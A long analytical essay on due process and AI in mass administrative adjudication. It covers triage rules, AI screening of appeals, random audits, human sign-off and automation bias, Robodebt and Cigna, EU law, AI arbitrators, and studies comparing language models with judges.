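These replies successfully defend a right to have an objection considered and answered, and any mistake corrected. They don't show that everyone needs an oral hearing, and they have not yet shown that a human has to consider the objection.

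### Whether the decision-maker must be human

European law comes close to the second premise. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. But Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on judging the quality of human review. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a computer-generated risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely remain in the community.

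Huq looked for a principle that would justify a general right to a human decision and found none. Accuracy is often a reason against such a right, because machine-learning tools tend to make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that either can do. A human reviewer can add errors. After 2005, when federal judges no longer had to follow a fairly mechanical set of sentencing guidelines, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Studies found that when probation officers overrode risk scores, they reduced accuracy.

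That evidence has limited force for benefits appeals. The probation officers were predicting behaviour, which statistical tools do well, whereas a tribunal mostly decides what happened and how a rule applies. The tribunal may also see evidence that the machine never had. Huq himself gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person discovered the mistake by looking into the result.

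Taylor's case shows the value of a check, but a human might not have to do it. Huq was writing mainly about tools that score people on a fixed set of inputs and can't use any other facts. A language model can read an unexpected explanation, request a document and compare the two, so the need to consider new reasons is a weaker argument for a human hearing than it was in 2020.

Dignity doesn't settle the matter either. Huq observes that it can be degrading to have a powerful stranger judge you in a few minutes, perhaps with dislike, and that some people might prefer an impersonal machine. The wish for a human could also be a habit of the present generation, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public preferences may eventually shift towards AI. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that human flaws alone don't make machines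 an improvement, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

Their point is strongest when a rule requires a moral judgment. Many laws depend on terms such as "reasonable", "good cause" or "undue hardship". Whether a mother had good cause to miss an appointment depends partly on what happened that morning and partly on how much the community should expect of her. Experiments with AI judges may show how often a model's answer matches a human judge's, but agreement alone doesn't give the model the standing to impose that expectation on her. A human official lives under the same rules and can be questioned or dismissed for applying them cruelly. Little of this matters in a dispute about whether the agency added up five payslips correctly.

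Accountability in general doesn't require a person to deliberate over every case, because an official can answer for a whole system. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and instead proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". That could mean people set the rules, hear challenges and supervise the system. The second premise is therefore plausible for moral judgments, and perhaps for deciding whether a witness is honest, but too strong as a claim about all hearings.

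### Whether the shortage is real

The third premise is an empirical claim, and whether it is true depends on funding and on which cases are counted. The Medicare appeals office nearly eliminated its backlog, partly because Congress paid for more judges. Platforms and agencies receive enormous numbers of challenges, but the first premise covers only people whom a decision seriously affects. Comparing every contested product listing with the number of judges in a country therefore shows very little about denied rights.

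A government that chose both the speed of the software and the size of the tribunal has a poor excuse for claiming that a tribunal with no time left owes nothing more. The argument that nobody can have a right to the impossible is stronger during a sudden surge that nobody could have foreseen, though even then the government would have to start adding capacity. *Mathews* allows cost to count against additional procedure, but the Court said that cost alone does not settle the question.

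Delay does not always deprive a claimant of the right to a hearing. A claimant with savings who waits four months and receives back pay has probably had what the law requires, but one who is evicted in the third month has not, whatever the tribunal eventually decides. People who never appeal are harder to classify. The right is normally a right to ask for a hearing, so the agency has not denied it to someone who understood the decision and chose not to appeal, but in practice it has denied it to someone who received a letter they couldn't understand.

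### Where the whole argument holds

The argument is sound when a case involves a serious loss that later payment can't repair, a dispute about the particular person, and a question that calls for human judgment, and the body responsible can't hear the case in time. A family may lose its only income because an official doubts a mother's account of why she missed an appointment. A disabled man may lose his home while he waits two years for a tribunal to hear a dispute about whether he is telling the truth about his pain. A suspended trader has a similar moral claim, though usually not one under the American constitution, if the platform's rule depends on something like good faith.

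The argument for an individual hearing fails for most removed posts and product listings, where a brief check is enough. It also fails for the 5,000 people whose student loans the agency counted as income. They have a right to their money, and they would get it sooner if the agency fixed the rule and reopened their cases without waiting for hearings.

Whether the invented tribunal is violating anyone's rights depends on how many of its cases meet the conditions about loss, personal facts and human judgment. Suppose 6,000 of its 30,000 challenges do, and each needs three times as much work as an average case. Together they would take as much time as 18,000 average cases. The tribunal has time for 20,000, so it could hear them all but would have very little time for the other 24,000 challenges. If 7,000 challenges met the conditions, it could not hear them all. If it hears cases in the order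 they arrive, it will deny some of these people a timely hearing even if there are far fewer of them, because it will be spending time on payslips and student loans.

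## Triage: choosing which cases people hear

A tribunal that can't hear everyone in time can use triage instead of taking cases in the order they arrive. It can reorder its queue, which changes who waits. It can refuse some cases, which changes who gets a hearing. Or it can spend less time on some cases, which spreads the same working hours over more people.

### The cμ rule

The best-known rule for ordering a queue is the cμ rule. The tribunal hears the case with the highest c × μ first, where c is the harm done by delaying the case per unit of time, and μ is the rate at which the tribunal could hear cases of that type. c × μ equals the harm per unit of delay divided by the time the case takes to hear.

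Suppose two invented cases are waiting.

| | Housing case | Payslip case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of each day's delay | $60 | $10 |
| Tribunal time needed | 2 days | ¼ day |
| Cost of delay ÷ time needed | 30 | 40 |

The payslip case goes first, even though that claimant has much less to lose. If the tribunal heard the housing case first, the payslip claimant would wait two extra days, which would cost $20. Hearing the payslip case first makes the housing claimant wait an extra quarter of a day, which costs $15. If each day's delay cost the housing claimant $100, the housing case would score 50 and go first.

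The rule minimises total losses from delay if each claimant's losses grow at a steady rate and the tribunal can keep up with its cases. It does not factor in how long anyone has waited, so newer cases keep overtaking slow, low-stakes ones. In an overloaded tribunal, some of those cases would never get a hearing.

At the invented tribunal, which has time for 20,000 average cases a year, suppose again that 6,000 of the 30,000 challenges are serious and take three times as long as average. The other 24,000 must then take half as long as average. A serious case takes six times as long as an ordinary one, so it goes first only if delay does the claimant more than six times as much harm. If delay does seven times as much harm, the tribunal hears all 6,000 serious cases and 4,000 of the others, leaving 20,000 people waiting. If it does five times as much, the tribunal hears all 24,000 ordinary cases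 and only about 2,700 of the serious ones. A fairly small mistake in estimating the harm from delay could therefore change which group the tribunal leaves waiting.

Losses also rarely grow steadily. A tenant may cope for two months and lose the home in the third. A 1995 extension, the generalised cμ rule, lets the harm from delay rise as a case ages, so an old payslip dispute can eventually overtake a new housing case. The scheduling problem is still hard, and *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method. But no ordering method creates more hearings, so in an overloaded tribunal, giving weight to age only changes which cases wait longer.

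Someone also has to estimate c. If the tribunal uses the money at stake, a trader with savings could go ahead of a family with none. Delaying an appeal does much less harm if the original decision was right, so a tribunal that wants to prioritize the appeals where delay does the most harm has to guess which ones will succeed.

### The US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court manages its workload mainly by refusing cases. Its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) records 3,856 filings in the term that ran from July 2024 to June 2025, 9% fewer than the year before. Of these, 2,527 came from people who had asked to proceed without paying the fees. The Court heard argument in 73 cases, about one for every 53 filings, and disposed of 64 of them in 56 signed opinions.

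The US Supreme Court normally takes a case if four of its nine justices vote to hear it. Its published criteria favour important questions of federal law, especially ones on which lower courts disagree. It rarely takes a case just because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule. Meta's Oversight Board also picks a few cases for their wider importance.

This system is designed to keep federal law consistent, and refusing a case leaves open whether the lower court decided it correctly. That is easier to accept because other judges have already heard the case. The regional federal appeals courts, which must decide most of the appeals that reach them, received 41,824 in the 2025 fiscal year. Refusing cases is harder to justify at the invented tribunal, because its hearing is the first time a person considers the claimant's objection.

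### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, uses all three forms of triage. Since 2009 it has ranked applications in seven categories, which *The Court's Priority Policy* sets out. The Court's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) gives the numbers of pending applications.

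| Category | Type of application | Pending at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---:|
| I | Urgent, such as a risk to the applicant's life or health | 610 |
| II | Important for the Convention system or of general interest | 124 |
| III | Core rights, with a direct threat to physical integrity and dignity | 10,067 |
| IV | Potentially well-founded, based on other rights | 6,658 |
| V | Issues the Court has already settled in a leading judgment | 30,047 |
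| VI–VII | Doubtful or clearly inadmissible | 5,958 |

At the European Court of Human Rights, single judges reject clearly inadmissible applications as soon as staff identify them. They decided 27,488 applications in 2025, 71% of the year's total. The Court varies how much work it puts into the rest, with committees of three judges handling many routine cases and chambers of seven handling harder ones. To reduce the backlog, it has introduced a shorter "summary-formula" judgment, according to its *How the Court works*. Most of the pending cases are in category V, where pilot judgments can help.

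The results resemble what the cμ rule would produce. Urgent cases go first because delay is harmful, and hopeless ones are dealt with quickly because they take little time. Category IV cases, which need real work but don't involve core rights, stalled. In 2021 there were 17,800 of them, and they took five to six years on average, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *A Court that matters/Une Cour qui compte* (2021). Public Law Project's *Appeals to The European Court of Human Rights* (2023) reports that about 24,000 serious but non-priority cases were still awaiting a first look by a judge, some after eight years or more.

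The Court responded in 2021 with more triage, picking out "impact" cases within category IV, such as those that might change a country's law or that raise a new human rights issue. If a case meets one of these criteria, the Court may also consider whether it has attracted media coverage or is politically sensitive. The average time to examine an impact case has since fallen from 64 months to 28, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog*, and the Court is aiming for 18.

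Category IV as a whole has shrunk by more than 11,000 cases since the start of 2021. But the Court decided only 420 category IV applications in 2024 and 860 in 2025, so unless it decided far more in earlier years, much of the fall must have another cause. Some cases may have moved to category V once the Court had settled the issue they raised, which would have kept them in the queue.

The policy directs judges' time to grave harm and to questions that affect many people. It doesn't set a maximum wait for other cases, and it can't protect the Court from a surge in applications. In the first ten months of 2026, new applications rose by 22% and the Court decided about 80% as many as it received. The backlog grew from 53,450 to 59,800, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics* (2026).

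### Screening appeals with AI

The invented tribunal could use an AI model to score each appeal by how likely it is that the agency's decision was wrong, then hear the 20,000 with the highest scores. If it chose cases at random, it would reach 8,000 of the 12,000 wrong decisions that people contest. If the model's selection included 90% of the wrong decisions, the tribunal would reach 10,800. To reach the additional 2,800 through random selection, it would have to hear another 7,000 cases.

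A screen doesn't have to be very good to achieve this. The 10,000 appeals it rejects would include 1,200 good ones and 8,800 bad ones, so it would need to reject only about half of the 18,000 bad appeals. But 12% of the people it turned away would have deserved to win.

The tribunal can test the screen on past appeals before using it, if it chose those appeals without the screen's help. Testing becomes harder once the screen is in use, because a tribunal that hears only high-scoring appeals never learns how many wrong decisions it missed. It could estimate this by hearing a random sample of the rejected appeals. In a sample of 500, it would expect to find about 60 wrong decisions, which implies a rate of roughly 9% to 15% among all rejected appeals. Those 500 hearings would replace 500 high-scoring ones, so the tribunal would correct about 210 fewer decisions that year.

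Such a sample can also show whose appeals the screen wrongly rejects. Suppose 500 of the 12,000 good appeals come from people with a rare illness, and the screen keeps only 40% of them because it was trained on few similar cases. It could still keep 90% of good appeals overall if it kept 92% of everyone else's. The illness would account for about 15 of the 60 wrong decisions in the sample, which an alert reviewer would notice. A screen trained on past rulings might also reject a new legal argument or an appeal by someone who writes badly, and it would copy any prejudice in the tribunal's earlier decisions.

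Claimants will learn what raises their scores on the screen. If mentioning eviction does, chatbots will mention it wherever they plausibly can. If everyone did this and the scores stopped being informative, the tribunal would be back to 8,000 corrections. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as a landlord's notice or the agency's own records, would be more reliable than the wording of the appeal. Keeping the criteria secret would also make them harder to exploit, but a rejected claimant could not tell whether the screen had made a mistake.

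The agency can learn more than any claimant because it sees thousands of results. If its staff notice that the tribunal never hears disputes about less than $200, they have little reason to prevent small errors. Hearing a random sample of rejected appeals would preserve some of their incentive to do so.

The tribunal could give low-scoring appeals a shorter review instead of refusing them. If a short review takes a fifth of the usual time, the tribunal could hear 17,500 cases fully and check the other 12,500 briefly. Suppose those 12,500 include 1,800 wrong decisions. The tribunal would correct more mistakes this way than by refusing 10,000 people, as long as the short reviews caught more than a third of the 1,800. Everyone would also get an answer from a person. However, reviewers who know an appeal has a low score might simply approve the agency's decision.

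### Random audits

Even a perfect screen would miss the invented agency's 38,000 wrong decisions that nobody contested. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a related point about American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They argue that due process must cover how courts are designed to reach accurate results at scale, as well as the opportunities courts give to litigants who can use them.

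A random audit doesn't depend on complaints. If auditors checked 1,000 of the agency's 970,000 uncontested decisions, they would expect to find about 39 errors, a rate of 3.9%. The usual 95% margin of error for a random sample is:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of decisions checked. The margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the auditors could estimate that between 26,000 and 50,000 uncontested decisions were wrong. That range is wide, but they could not have worked out even that much from the tribunal's reversal rate. The margin depends almost entirely on the sample size, so an agency with ten times as many decisions would need no more checks for the same margin. Halving the margin would take 4,000 checks.

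If each check took as long as a hearing, the audit would use 5% of the tribunal's time and directly correct only 39 decisions. The same time spent on randomly chosen appeals would correct 400. The audit is worthwhile only if the agency acts on it. Suppose 13 of the 39 errors came from one faulty rule. The agency could then search its records for everyone the rule had affected. That might be 12,600 people, though the sample has so few cases that the true number might be half that.

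### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes about veterans' benefits, ran a random review programme for nearly 15 years. Staff attorneys checked 5% to 10% of draft decisions, and when they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo before the decision went out. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and reduce how many decisions a higher court overturned or sent back.

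Because the Board chose the drafts for review at random, researchers could compare them with the unreviewed ones as if in an experiment. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) used data on more than 500,000 cases and found that the reviewed decisions fared no better in the courts. A companion paper, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), also found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

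The researchers blame the way the Board counted errors. The Board reported its accuracy to Congress as 91% to 95%, and stricter reviewers would have lowered that figure. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the reviewers used an extremely deferential standard. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of errors, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office.

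Like any reversal rate, the three-quarters figure covers only decisions that people appealed. Courts also often return a case because the Board explained its decision badly, which doesn't mean that the veteran should have won. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed decisions is much stronger evidence, because chance determined which decisions were reviewed.

The programme has continued in a similar form. Elizabeth Curda, a director at the congressional watchdog GAO, told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that attorneys checked about 300 drafts a month, which gives an annual margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. But they counted only errors that the Board considered "undebatable", and judges could ignore their advice. GAO could not verify the accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined. Over three years, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions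 that veterans appealed.

An audit with a narrow margin of error can still be wrong if it defines errors poorly. If the invented agency's auditors recognised only half of the mistakes in their sample, they would report an error rate of about 2%, give or take 0.9 points, and the true rate of 3.9% would fall well outside that range. Auditors from outside the agency who decided each case without seeing the original result would be less likely to miss mistakes, but they would take longer over each case.

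### Deciding claims by sampling

An audit estimates how many decisions are wrong. Some judges and officials have gone further and used a sample to decide cases that nobody examined. *Statistical Adjudication* (Bone, 1993) describes the method, in which a court groups similar cases, decides a random sample individually and combines the results statistically to produce outcomes for the whole group.

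The best-known attempt came in a Texas asbestos case, *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (Parker, 1990). Judge Robert Parker had 2,298 claims from workers and their families against makers of asbestos insulation. Trying them one by one, at 30 a month, would have taken six and a half years, while more than 5,000 newer cases accumulated. Another 448 members of the class had already died waiting.

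Parker divided the claims into five disease categories and drew 160 at random, between 15 and 50 from each. Juries decided how much each of the 160 should receive. Parker planned to give every other claimant the average award for their disease, which ranged from about $544,000 for asbestosis to $1.22 million for mesothelioma, an untreatable cancer. The plaintiffs agreed to give up their individual awards, but the companies objected.

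Averaging awards affects the two sides differently. If three claimants deserve $100,000, $300,000 and $800,000 and each receives $400,000, the company pays the right total, but none of the three gets the right amount. The companies' better objection was that they might be paying people their products had not harmed. The juries had to assume that each claimant's exposure to asbestos was enough to cause disease, and they never decided which company's asbestos it was.

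A federal appeals court threw out the plan in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc* (Garwood, 1998). Texas law required proof that a company's product had caused each person's illness, and the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution gave the company a right to have a jury decide that question. The judges did not rule separately on due process. Parker had expected the companies to demand individual trials and considered this a tactic, because they knew that most of the cases would never be tried without some shortcut. His argument is a serious reply to an objection based on fairness, but it doesn't prove whose product caused each person's illness.

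Sampling also fails if the sample isn't random. In a case against Chevron with about 3,000 claimants, a trial judge let each side pick 15 people for a first trial. The appeals court rejected any use of the results beyond those 30 people because the parties would have chosen the best and worst cases, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Chevron U.S.A., Inc* (1997).

Medicare routinely uses sampling to recover overpayments from healthcare providers. Judge Gregg Costa explained in a ruling about a home healthcare company that there are too many claims to audit each one, so the law lets officials extrapolate from a sample if it shows "a sustained or high level of payment error". In *Ashli Healthcare, Inc. v. Kennedy* (E.D. Cal. 2025), an auditor examined 90 claims and extrapolated the results to 5,545, producing a bill of $1,354,864. With simple scaling, each dollar of error in that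 sample would change the bill by about $62, so a provider has good reason to contest individual claims. Ashli's bill fell after the first level of appeal accepted some of the claims the auditor had rejected.

Providers object that Medicare takes their money over claims nobody has reviewed, which seems to violate due process. The usual reply is that the estimate is only a starting point. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Maxmed v. Price* that extrapolation creates a presumption the provider can rebut by attacking the statistics or by showing that the auditor misjudged particular claims in the sample. This reply is convincing for a large hospital chain, but a small provider may not be able to afford a statistician, in which case the estimate stands.

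Medicare's authority to extrapolate doesn't clearly extend to Medicare Advantage insurers. A 2023 rule would have let officials extrapolate when they audited payments to these insurers, but a Texas judge struck it down in September 2025, according to Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025). The government appealed and filed its *Defendants' Opening Brief* (2026) in March 2026.

Sampling suits Medicare's audits because each audit covers a single provider's claims, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out for that provider. They would not cancel out for benefits claimants, who usually have one claim each. Suppose the invented tribunal sampled its 30,000 appeals, found that 40% deserved to succeed and awarded everyone 40% of what they had asked for. If each appeal were for $1,000, the agency would pay the correct total of $12 million. But the 12,000 people who deserved to succeed would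 each be $600 short, and the other 18,000 would each receive $400 they were not owed.

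## Delegation: human sign-off and AI adjudicators

Delegation can have a machine examine every case, whereas sampling settles cases that nobody has examined. Under human sign-off, software proposes each decision and a person approves it before it takes effect. An AI adjudicator reviews a decision after someone challenges it.

### The arithmetic of sign-off

Suppose the invented agency hires 20 reviewers to approve its model's decisions. If each works 1,600 hours a year, they have 32,000 hours between them, or about 115 seconds for each of the million decisions. In that time a reviewer can notice that two names don't match, but can't read a medical history. Giving every decision 15 minutes would take about 156 reviewers.

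Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Suppose they catch 20% of the model's 50,000 wrong decisions and wrongly change 1% of the 950,000 right ones. They would correct 10,000 decisions and spoil 9,500, for a net gain of 500. Sign-off reduces the number of errors only if:

c × 50,000 > f × 950,000

Here c is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f is the share of right decisions that they change to wrong ones. At this agency, where the model's error rate is 5%, review reduces errors only if c is more than 19 times f. If the error rate fell to 1%, c would have to be more than 99 times f, so a better model's decisions are harder for a hurried reviewer to improve.

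The agency could spend the money on its tribunal instead. If a hearing takes four hours, 32,000 hours would allow 8,000 more hearings and, with cases chosen at random, 3,200 more corrections. Sign-off would do better if reviewers wrongly changed only 0.5% of correct decisions, because the net gain would then be 5,250. It would also reach people who never appeal. Alternatively, the agency could have reviewers check only refusals. If there were 200,000, each would get nearly ten minutes.

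### Automation bias

These figures depend on whether reviewers notice the machine's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) measured radiologists' automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

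Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study in which forty clinicians each looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with assistance. That is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show whether the AI made them less accurate overall.

Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from a human expert. Equal deference would still be a problem for an agency that relies on human sign-off, because a reviewer who defers to any advice isn't checking it.

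Workload probably makes it worse. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. The officials described heavy workloads and said that staff outside the digital units tended to see overseeing an imperfect tool as an extra burden. Compliance teams usually got involved when a project started or changed, with little continuous supervision afterwards.

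Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies calling for such oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its form of oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

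How strong Green's argument is depends on what the agency would do without the oversight. If it would have abandoned the system, a useless sign-off has caused the harm the system does. Even a weak check might help a little if the agency would have run the system anyway, provided the reviewers don't overturn too many correct decisions.

The experiment Green wants need not be expensive. Over a year, the invented agency could add 500 decisions it knows are wrong to the reviewers' queue, and withdraw them before they affected anyone. If the reviewers caught 100, the agency would know that c was roughly 16% to 24%. Rechecking a sample of the decisions the reviewers changed would show how many correct ones they were making wrong.

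### Cigna and Robodebt

A 2023 ProPublica investigation showed how little review a human signature can involve. Cigna, an American health insurer, used software to flag claims for treatments that weren't on its list of acceptable ones for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the invented agency's 20 reviewers could approve a year's decisions in about 17 hours each. Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, that it sped up payment of routine claims and that it was used only after patients had received treatment. Those patients could still be left with the bill, and Cigna estimated in an internal document that only about 5% of them would appeal.

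Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government stopped having staff investigate possible welfare overpayments. The scheme took someone's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income that person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The automated scheme flagged about 20,000 a week and left people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

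A rule that only requires a human in the process would have prohibited Robodebt but allowed Cigna's denials. A caseworker could have found the mistake in a Robodebt case by telephoning one employer. Cigna had a doctor sign off on every denial, but the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each, which was too little to make a difference.

### What European law requires

Under EU law, an automated score can count as a decision even if a person formally makes the final one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score predicting whether a customer would repay, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such decisions require safeguards and are lawful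 only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent.

By the same reasoning, if an agency's reviewers almost always approve the model's output, the model could legally count as the decision-maker. The court did not say how often a person has to disagree with the model, and reviewers might rarely disagree only because the model is good.

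Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As Bauer explains, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes eligibility for essential public benefits and the administration of justice, so it would probably cover both the invented agency's model and an AI that heard the appeals.

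These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that other EU safety laws already regulate. Even then they will be hard to enforce. A regulator can confirm that a reviewer exists and has attended a course, but as Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out, neither shows that the reviewer could catch an error. Bauer thinks a contractual promise to pay when the system fails would be better evidence. It would at least give the provider a reason to find out whether its reviewers actually check the system's decisions.

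### AI in arbitration and in courts

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Its announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes a system trained on past construction awards. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises if necessary and authorises.

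By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). A party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree. Without any awards to measure, the association's claims about speed are forecasts, and they vary. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes cases taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, while *The AI Arbitrator* reports time savings that start at 20% to 25% and cost savings of 35% to 45%.

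If the hypothetical tribunal cut its cost per case by 40%, it could hear about 33,000 cases a year on its present budget, enough for all 30,000 challenges. That would be a great improvement if the savings came from having the AI do the summarising and formatting. But if they came from members reading less themselves, the members would be signing off on cases instead of hearing them.

At least one company has tried to remove the human arbitrator. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who built and sell an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus, say in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* that it performs as well as human arbitrators. It costs a flat $10,000 for disputes that they say would otherwise cost $100,000. A law professor told Bloomberg Government that American courts might not enforce an award that no person has signed. If they did, the loser would have few ways to object, since federal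 law generally stops judges from examining an arbitrator's reasoning.

A California bill, SB 574, may rule out both products by barring arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The Daily Journal judged that the wording at the time would make the association's tool virtually unusable in the state, and the association opposes the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the governor, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026).

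Judges use AI with less publicity. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Because most of the sample did not reply, the true figures could be quite different, especially if judges who avoid AI were less likely to reply.

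### Experiments comparing models with judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. In the four versions of a simulated war crimes appeal, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings and the defendant's character did not, though character had some influence on the judges.

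Posner described a follow-up in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner was not persuaded that this made the models better judges. Posner said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and that few people would want them on the bench.

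*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a much larger study, supports the point about rigidity. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

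That would be a serious defect in a case like the mother who missed an appointment, unless the rule requires a judgment about fairness. "Good cause" does, and models seem better at such questions. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) gave people and 26 models the same 25 legal questions about what was reasonable, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the people's. A legislature that wants an AI adjudicator to show mercy might therefore do better to write a standard into the rule than to hope the model will depart from a strict rule.

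Sympathy can still affect models' judgments in some settings. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less influenced than people by someone's prestige, but more likely to judge a person favorably for having been a victim.

Critics dispute that results like these justify using models in court. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, even for interpreting a word in a contract. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), objects that people wrongly treat a chatbot as a way to look up ordinary American English, when its answers also depend on how a company trained and tuned it.

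Some of the evidence against models is out of date. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models that took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals board scored below 40% for legal reasoning, but stronger models have since replaced them. A more lasting limitation is that in most of these experiments the model is given a clear set of facts. A benefits tribunal spends much of its time establishing the facts when letters are missing and claimants remember things differently.

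### The case for AI adjudicators

The right comparison for an AI adjudicator is human adjudication as it exists, not an ideal judge with unlimited time. The people at the invented tribunal leave 10,000 challenges a year unheard, and human adjudicators often disagree with one another. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had an 88% chance of success before one immigration judge and a 5% chance before another in the same court. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision rules to individual judges' rulings, tried each judge's rules on the others' cases, and found that most of the judges were not consistent with one another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models disagree on legal questions far less than people do, even when the models come from different families.

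An agency can also test a model in ways it can't test a person. Estimating a model's error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 cases with known answers, however many decisions the model makes. Measuring each member of a 50-member tribunal equally well would take about 90,000 cases, which is four and a half years of the tribunal's work. Testers can also give a model the same file twice with only the claimant's name changed, whereas a person would remember the first file.

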